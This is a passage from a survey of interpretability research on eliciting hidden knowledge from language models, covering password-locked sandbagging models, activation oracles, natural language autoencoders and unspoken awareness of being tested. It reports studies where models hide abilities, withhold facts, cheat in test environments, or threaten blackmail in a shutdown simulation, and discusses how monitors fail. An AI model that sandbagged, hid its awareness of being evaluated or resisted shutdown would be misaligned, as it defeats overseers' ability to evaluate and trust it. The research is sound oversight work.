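Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied when fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no known prompt does. They trained models to solve problems well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these locked models without using the password.

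On programming and mathematics problems, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

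The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often fell far short of their own performance with the password, however many examples they saw. When the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers) usually worked if the locked model sometimes found a right answer by itself. On mathematics, the model found too few right answers, and training recovered much less of its performance.

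In a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models like these to imitate weaker ones unless given a password, and another team tried to tell them from ordinary models. The auditors classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could also train the models. Training on one correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so the auditors struggled to use it as a test, and a developer can remove sandbagging this way without being able to show that it was there.

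Fine-tuning also brought out more facts from the censored models. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on honest replies about other subjects, then asked 90 sensitive questions ten times each and counted the true facts in the answers. For the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%.

### Revealed or taught

When a model scores better after fine-tuning, training may have made it use something it already had, or given it something new. Comparing scores before and after can't show which happened, because an ability the model never shows looks the same as one it lacks. Knowing the training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that imitating good examples can give a model behaviours it could not have produced before, while reinforcement learning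 may only make existing ones more frequent.

The clearest evidence is that the honesty examples used to fine-tune the censored models contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so they could not have taught the models the facts that came out. Likewise, one solved programming problem can't teach a model to program. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the censored models' answers more truthful, which suggests that fine-tuning worked partly by weakening the censorship.

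When the training data does cover the subject, researchers can measure how much the model learned from it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a quantity in bits:

EDL = Σ_i ℓ_i − n · L

Here ℓ_i is the model's log loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The sum is the total code length needed to encode the training answers with the model as it improves. Subtracting n · L removes the part the finished model still can't predict, and the remainder measures how much useful information training put into the weights.

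Suppose the bank fine-tunes two models on 100 contracts labelled forged or genuine. Both start at a loss of 1 bit per contract, the same as guessing, and end at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 after a single contract, so its losses total 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits and its EDL is 10.9 − 100 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its losses total about 55 bits and its EDL is about 45. Their final accuracy could be identical, but the second model learned about fifty times as much from the labels. The first could probably already recognise forgeries and only needed to learn what the bank was asking.

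"Probably" is necessary because a small EDL isn't proof. In toy examples, Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, and that learning the format of an answer produces a quick early gain separate from learning the ability.

If the bank can find a model that can't recognise forgeries, it can use that model as a control and give it the same training. If the control's score rises just as fast, the training is teaching the skill, and the first model's improvement is weak evidence of what it knew before.

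The introspection adapters fall between the two explanations. Their training doesn't include the target model's hidden behaviour, so it can't have taught them which behaviour to name. But it does teach them how to report one, which the plain model may not have been able to do. Among Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on new behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Like a probe, an adapter shows that the model holds the information in a form that training can reach, but not that anyone could have got it by asking the original model.

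### Planted secrets and natural ones

Planted secrets may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations even when the model is doing something else. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that these traces made methods using activations work unrealistically well on the secret word. The results in the table above come from models they retrained with ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in.

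A secret added at the end of training may also be easier to bring out than one that was there from the start. In a test with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many examples to unlock a model that had been locked throughout its training as one locked by later fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues found a similar difference in self-reports. The model reported a planted behaviour in 22–26% of replies when they planted it after training the adapter, but in 8–10% when it was already in the model on which they trained the adapter.

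The censored Qwen models are a better test because their developers, not the researchers, taught them to withhold facts. Some methods that worked on the planted secrets also worked on these models. Having the model continue plain text with no chat format worked well, as did filling the prompt with earlier questions and truthful answers. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But having the model write the user's side made its answers less honest, though this method had scored highest on all three planted secrets. The larger model usually finished the user's message, then wrote another censored reply.

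The framing of the question also mattered. When the researchers showed a censored model its own earlier answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored. When they asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

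This test has its own bias towards easy cases. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely over ones they always refused, so at least some of the facts were already fairly easy to elicit. Even with this bias, no method removed every falsehood.

As with the planted secrets, the models could state these facts but had been trained not to. Most of the methods work by getting round that training. Nobody trained the bank's model to hide forgeries. If it fails to mention the notary's licence because it never represented the conflict between the dates in a form it could report, these methods have no suppression to remove. The investigator can then infer little about whether they would help from their success on models trained to keep secrets.

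## Translating activations into sentences

The investigator can rephrase the question, steer the bank's model or fine-tune it, but that model still writes the answer. Alternatively, a second model can read the first one's activations and answer the question in ordinary sentences, so the answer doesn't depend on what the first model would say. If the activations of the bank's model represented the forgery while it wrote its summary, the second model's answer might mention the forgery even though the first model's did not.

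The simplest method inserts an activation into the prompt of a copy of the model, without any additional training, and asks the copy about it. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the second model. They gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained another model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant uses, with the right answers based on the hidden instruction.

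### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to many kinds of question. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one it will read. Its prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each of the target's activations, v_i, to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, h_i:

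h′_i = h_i + ‖h_i‖ · v_i / ‖v_i‖

The scaling gives v_i the same length as h_i. If h_i has length 10 and v_i has length 200, scaling shrinks v_i to a twentieth of its length. This gives activations from any layer comparable strength, but it discards their original lengths.

| Training task | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, from LatentQA | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction |
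| Classification, from seven datasets | "Is this statement true?" | Existing labels |
| Context prediction | Give the 12 tokens before or after these activations | The text itself |

The full training set had about one million examples. The researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, then tested them on fine-tuned versions of those models, whose activations were not in the training data.

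Three of the four main tests used the secret-keeping models from the previous section. The oracle beat the best earlier activation-based method at naming the secret word (21% of the time against 4%) and on the encoded instruction (a score of 59 against 52). It matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets, but not on the encoded instruction, where having the model write the user's message had scored 96.8. In the fourth test, an agent used the oracle to work out what narrow fine-tuning had taught a model, such as giving risky financial advice. The agent did about as well as with an existing activation-based method, and slightly better than with text-only methods.

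Activation oracles answer confidently whether or not they are right. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle to predict whether the target model was about to answer A or B, and its AUC was 0.55, where chance is 0.5. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of the Qwen3 oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

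### When the reader reconstructs the prompt

Suppose an oracle reads activations from the bank's model and outputs that the notary signed before getting a licence. The bank's model may have represented that the signing came first, or the oracle may have recovered the two dates from the activations and compared them itself, as a sufficiently expressive probe could. The second possibility is called text inversion, because the oracle reconstructs the prompt and answers from that.

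Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that common tests can't establish whether a reader is reporting information from a model's activations or answering from the prompt and its own knowledge. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA reader of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as Llama given the text and no activations. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama got 82% of the currency questions right this way, compared with 78% for the reader using the same layer.

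They also fine-tuned a target on facts about invented people, which the reader could learn only from the target. The reader gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts followed stereotypes associated with the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so it had mostly been guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, they taught such facts to the reader but not the target. The reader still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained it.

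Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results on their own version of this test. Their open-model oracles answered about 14% of questions about the invented people correctly, against 5% for untrained copies, and the Haiku oracle reached 35%. Some of this information must have come from the targets, because it was nowhere else. But the fine-tuned open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, far more than the oracles did by reading activations. The targets' input was only "My name is" and a name, so most of the facts may have been in their weights but not yet in their activations.

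### Better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute some of the invention and vagueness to the LatentQA data in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). If the activations don't contain the answer to a training question, training rewards a plausible guess. To make replacement data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. Sonnet aimed for questions that couldn't be answered from the text of the first part but might be answered from its activations.

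The researchers made three other changes. They trained the oracle to predict tokens from the target's own writing instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. On AObench, their set of eleven tests, where guessing scores 0, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. A combined score for avoiding invented detail rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low, and the researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal.

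They also found that some of the oracles' apparent failures came from misplaced thresholds, like those in the logic task. On a test for flattery, the original oracle tended to answer "No" and was right half the time, but its margins had an AUC of 0.83. On the secret word, an open question, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the items had such an answer.

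In one test, the task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when reading only the last activation and 2.10 when reading the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen's own when it was asked the same question with the full text in view.

Text inversion remains hard to rule out. One AObench test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text, so the tokens alone can't explain a difference in its answers, and the new oracles did much better on it. But the earlier text is also part of the prompt, so an oracle could still answer by recovering that text from the activations. When the researchers trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations, it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't treat it as strong evidence.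 They also never got an oracle to do significantly better than a linear probe on narrow tasks, even after training it on them.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only the question it receives, and that question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system that describes activations without being asked a question. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but they can measure how well the activation can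 be rebuilt from it.

Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E over h and z ~ V(h) of [‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is an activation, scaled to length 1, and z is a description sampled from the verbalizer. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average activation, h̄, would have an FVE of about 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between activations and h̄, and 0.15 between reconstructions and the original activations, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

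The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. This objective doesn't require readable text, and in early runs the descriptions sometimes turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts using Claude Opus 4.5's descriptions of passages, which included what a model reading them must be "thinking about". They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that starting point. The FVE was 0.3–0.4 after this first stage and 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

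Editing the description of an activation can change what the target model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. Opus then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only show that putting the word "mouse" in the description makes the model more likely to write about mice. In a second case, a system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led Opus to give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't mention any numbers.

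The researchers also used the method to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, and to audit the model from the previous section that exploits a reward model's flaws. An agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed, but they did not find significantly more of the individual behaviours. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents describing the flaws, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

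The verbalizer in this audit began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the fictional research on reward models in its own weights. Li and colleagues' reverse experiment shows why this matters. The verbalizer may have read the information from the activation, or it may have produced the information from its own weights when given an activation about a recipe. Either would help an auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective, but only reading it from the activation would show that the target represented the objective at that moment.

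### Invented detail and the choice of layer

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from the four open-model autoencoders that Anthropic released. One language model compared each claim in a description with the source text. Another was given only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

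| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be mostly false and still identify its source because the errors stay close to the subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus autoencoder named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of the Opus autoencoder's claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims that recur at several tokens more than claims that appear once.

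It is less clear whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued in their Claude models, while Lek and colleagues found that the rate rose with the FVE in three open models. Rewarding true claims directly seems to work if done briefly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for 50 steps at the end of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

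An overseer would need to tell a true description from a similar false one. To test this, Denamganaï (2026) wrote a true account of each conversation and several false ones that changed one or two details, as reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. A language model then ranked the accounts, scoring 0% if it did no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% for a perfect ranking. When it read the autoencoder's descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When it read the transcript instead, it scored 92–100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation they came from than for distinguishing these similar accounts.

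The transcript can't reveal everything, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe detected this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges could infer little about its effect from them. The same was true of an activation oracle's answers.

Results also depend on the layer. In the audit, one autoencoder read a layer just before the model's midpoint, and its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias. Others read a layer two-thirds of the way through, and their descriptions named individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoder, trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, recovered six of the secret words more reliably when they gave it an earlier layer, and giving it 28 layers at once also helped. A description that omits the forgery is therefore weak evidence that the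 bank's model failed to detect it, especially if the investigator has read only one layer and position.

### What a trained reader can show

Even a correct description that doesn't come from text inversion shows only that a trained reader can put the information into words. The target model hasn't had that training, and its later layers may never turn the activation into an answer. As with the introspection adapters, training can supply the ability to describe an internal state.

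Bazzani and Mossing provide some of the best evidence that the two differ. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of old prose, and the native language of someone writing in English. They tried 32 wordings of each question, giving Qwen either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations at 4–8 places in the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every wording, so the choice of wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

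This suggests that Qwen's activations hold information about writers that Qwen fails to use when asked. But the verbalizer first learned from descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading the passages, so it may have learned from Claude how to infer a writer's background. Training another copy of Qwen on those descriptions, with the text as input instead of activations, would help separate these explanations. The gap also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred all three traits from the text much more accurately than Qwen did, so reading its activations could add less.

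### Reconstruction as a measure of the share

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 seems to show how much of an activation can be expressed in language. It is about ten times the 6–7% of a concept vector's variance that lies in the J-space, but the two figures measure different things. The J-space figure comes from adding up a few fixed word directions, while the FVE comes from a reconstructor, which is a language model that can infer a great deal from a sentence.

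This inflates the FVE. The target computed its activation from the prompt, so a copy of the target could recompute it exactly from a description that quoted the whole prompt. The FVE would be 1, even though the description contained nothing the model had worked out. Real descriptions are too short to quote a long contract, but even a short quotation can raise the FVE substantially. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8.

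False descriptions can score nearly as well as ordinary ones. Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, but its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained in the usual way. The false statements still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain the high score. An autoencoder started from only the paragraphs about the last token reached 0.67.

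Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a truthful description. Let π be any reversible rewriting of texts, such as one that swaps "forged" and "genuine". If the verbalizer applies π and the reconstructor first undoes it, the result is the same:

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the new descriptions would get every verdict backwards. The evidence on whether such private codes arise in practice is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found no private code in the Qwen autoencoder but some sign of one in the Gemma autoencoder, whose own reconstructor could recover activations from its descriptions better than an outside one could. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*,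 argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

The FVE can also miss information that a description contains. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two average to zero. The best guess therefore has the same expected error as it would without the description, so training doesn't reward the description. They propose rewarding descriptions for helping to remove noise from an activation, which would reward this kind of information too.

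A higher FVE also doesn't mean that a description contains more of what an auditor needs. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems after the first 100 training steps, while reconstruction continued to improve. The sign of a forgery might account for a thousandth of the variance, so a description could omit it while lowering FVE very little.

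A better measure would count only what the description adds to the recent text. In Bazzani and Mossing's comparison, the last 12 tokens left 0.36 of the variance unexplained. The autoencoder recovered about 0.16 of the total variance, or 44% of the unexplained part. Some of this gain probably comes from earlier parts of the prompt rather than from anything the model had worked out.

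## Unspoken awareness of being tested

Suppose a bank tests a model before using it on real applications by mixing forged contracts into a batch of loan applications, and the model flags every forgery. If the model represented the forgeries as planted by the bank, this result is weak evidence of how it will treat a forgery from a real customer. The model's reasoning might not mention a test even though its activations distinguish the planted contracts from customers' contracts.

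Test awareness is a model's representation that someone is evaluating it rather than using it for a real task. It is the best-documented case of safety-relevant information that models often represent without stating. Published rates range from under 1% to 96%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

### What the rates count

The most common way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to have a second model read its written reasoning and mark any remark about being in a test. Another is to ask the model afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured both spontaneous remarks and later answers in two Claude models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) quotes AISI's results.

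Other measures use the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used probes, and Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder. For its newer models, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 6 or more requires the internal signs to connect to a concrete choice the model made.

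The most recent figure is AISI's for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

| What counts as awareness | Model and setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mentions a test unprompted | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | AISI, in Donnelly and colleagues |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | |
| The model recognises the test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | AISI, in Donnelly and colleagues |
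| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | |
| A probe scores test prompts as more test-like than chats | Six open models | AUC above 0.7 at the best layer | Heidari and colleagues |
| At least one of 50 descriptions of activations refers to a test | Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 26% | Anthropic |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, destructive coding test | 16% | |
| | Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% | |
| Internal signs of awareness connect to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | cheema |
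| The model considers that it may be in an evaluation | Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | 96% | AISI, in 凤凰网 |

Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested about as often as it recognized a test when asked, so its mentions were a fair guide to what it would answer. In Opus 4.6, spontaneous mentions fell to about a fifth of their previous level, while recognition when asked more than tripled. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

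However, unspoken awareness probably does not account for all of the 43-point difference in Opus 4.6. The question may lead the model to connect clues that it had not connected while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as one reason to read activations instead. Their other reason is that asking relies on the model to report its suspicions honestly.

The internal measures also depend on how awareness is defined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only cases where the awareness also shaped a substantive choice, so the increase may be larger than it looks. On that stricter definition, Opus 5 scored 32% and Opus 5.5 scored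 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about in which direction, or by how much, awareness changed the choices.

### What the autoencoder found

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software projects. The 26% for this benchmark is the share of problems with at least one sign of awareness among 50 randomly chosen tokens of the response. If the tokens were independent, the chance of flagging a transcript would be

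P(flag) = 1 − (1 − q)^50

where q is the chance that the description at one token refers to a test. A q of just 0.6% gives 26%. The figure is therefore compatible with descriptions that hardly ever mention a test, and it doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was 26% sure of being in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. That comparison is more convincing, because the rate in ordinary use was below 1%. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the autoencoder flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

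A second model decided which descriptions counted. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format" because the phrase names the benchmark, but not "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code", which only describes the work. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the second model's on 97% of them.

The readings exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Its statements exceeded 5% on only one test, a simulation that checks whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned suspicion, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

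The readings also did worst on the blackmail test, where they found awareness less often than the model stated it. The responses run to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 can easily miss the passage where the model states its suspicion. If one token in 200 carries the signal, the sample misses it 78% of the time. Even tokens right next to the statement had descriptions that made no reference to a test, so sampling isn't the whole problem. An overseer can't take a reading that finds no awareness as a sign that the model was unaware.

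Nobody can observe directly whether a model took a situation for a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to make this more or less likely and checked whether the readings rose or fell accordingly. Steering towards a "being tested" direction raised the readings on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered them. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more natural. For instance, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The readings stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

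The steering result partly follows from the method, since the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads. The rewriting avoids that problem but changes the text. A verbalizer might infer from traces of a question's format that the question comes from a benchmark, whether or not the target model had inferred this.

### Agreement on average, disagreement by prompt

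Heidari and colleagues measured both what six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, represent about tests and what they write about them. Each probe is the average difference between a model's activations on the two prompts in 16 pairs of short prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model is told that it is talking to a real user, and in the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

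The researchers then used the probe to score real chats and questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the best layer separated the two with an AUC above 0.7, although some layers did worse than chance, especially in the Olmo 3 models. Chats also differ from benchmark questions in style, which may account for part of this separation. This concern is somewhat reduced because the probe learned from statements about who was asking, not from the benchmark.

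The models rarely mentioned being tested. They answered 1,000 MASK questions three times each, and GPT-5.4 graded every reply from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (changing its strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's replies got a 0, and at most 0.2% got a 2 or a 3. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to choose the lower grade when in doubt, which lowers the measured rate of awareness.

On average, the two measures rise and fall together. Heidari and colleagues tested copies of two Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training. The base models already distinguished tests from chats to some extent. After developers trained them to imitate good replies, the probes became more accurate and remarks about tests became more common. In the larger Olmo, the share of replies with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final one.

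For individual prompts, there was almost no agreement. The rank correlation between a prompt's probe score and its grade stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a share p of replies shows any awareness, and each reply counts separately, even a perfect probe can't reach a rank correlation above about

√(3p(1 − p))

This limit is 0.38 when p is 5%, and 0.07 for the model that showed signs of awareness in 0.17% of its replies. Every prompt in the comparison also came from a test, so there were no ordinary chats on which both measures could be low. The highest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, is about half of what was possible. But the best random direction reached 0.134 in the same model, and random directions did better than the probe in four of the six models. These scores would give an overseer little help in identifying replies that concealed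 awareness.

Steering along the probe's direction made models write about tests, raising the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points. As with injected words, steering along a direction can make a model say something even if the direction doesn't predict when the model will say it without steering.

### A model that marks its own awareness

To check a detector of unspoken awareness, researchers need to know when the model was aware of being tested. They can't reliably infer this from the source of a prompt, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to mark its own answers when it believes it is being tested. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it on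 edited transcripts that kept the symbol but left out any reasoning about tests.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the finished model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers when the system prompt identified it as a member of the invented family. It remarked that it was answering a test question in 17.0% of cases, about half the original model's 34.5%.

The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes and 22 ways of scoring the words in the Jacobian lens. They also asked activation oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. None of these methods consistently beat chance at detecting the awareness.

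The researchers built all these tools on the original model without using the symbol, because an auditor of a real model would have no such label to train on. A probe trained on the symbol might do much better, so the awareness may be decodable even though these tools missed it.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. Given harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, the original model voiced suspicion of an evaluation in 14.0% of replies, but the trained model added the symbol to only 5.0%. In simulations that give an agent a chance to misbehave, the figures were 13.5% and 0.2%. The trained model seems to add the symbol more when a prompt looks like an exam question than when it suspects a trap, but suspicion of a trap matters more in safety tests. This mismatch may explain some of the failures, but not all, because some of the probes had learned from remarks about test questions.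 Donnelly and colleagues did not try autoencoders, so the 26% figure lacks this kind of check.

### Suppressing the awareness

Awareness of being tested matters most to an overseer if it changes what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests. When the researchers suppressed the J-lens directions for these words in the blackmail simulation, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. They conclude that suppressing a model's recognition of a test can reveal harmful tendencies it otherwise conceals.

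As Nanda cautions, removing a word's direction may mainly stop the model from writing the word. Here, if the model would normally have written that the scenario looked fictional and then declined to blackmail, it must continue some other way. The blackmail could then result from this gap in the written reasoning and be weak evidence about unspoken awareness. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only runs in which the intact model never writes such words, or by keeping the text fixed and measuring the next token.

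The directions may also represent more than tests. Dehaene and colleagues note that "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the J-space when the model read fabricated search results. Removing these directions might make a model more likely to believe everything it reads, including the threat to shut it down. That would still be worrying, because the model's good behaviour would have depended on doubting the story, but it would not be a finding about awareness of being evaluated.

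*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment that changes only the prompt. In an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the original prompt, and in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

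peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the line might have reduced cheating simply by hinting that someone would object to it. Still, it suggests that being told about a test can matter a great deal to one model and hardly at all to its predecessor. It also suggests that Fable 5.2 was not already acting as if in a test in many of the runs where it cheated, or the line would have told it nothing new.

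### When a model mentions tests more often

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that help overseers follow models' behavior are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some have weakened faster than they expected. The 96% for Mythos 5.2 might still look reassuring, because if a model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of episodes, at most 4% can contain awareness that it never expressed.

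That limit applies only to the test in question, and unspoken awareness doesn't necessarily fall when spoken awareness rises. Suppose an older model recognises 40 of 100 tests and mentions this in ten of them, while a newer one recognises 90 and mentions it in 50. The newer model mentions being tested five times as often, and does so in a larger share of the tests it recognises (56% against 25%). But the number of tests it recognises without mentioning it has risen from 30 to 40.

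With counting by episode, one remark near the start is enough, even if the model doesn't mention the test again when it makes the decision that matters. "This might be a test" also counts the same whether the model's activations represent a faint possibility or near certainty. A model that mentions possible tests all the time, even in ordinary work, could score 96% without being able to tell the difference.

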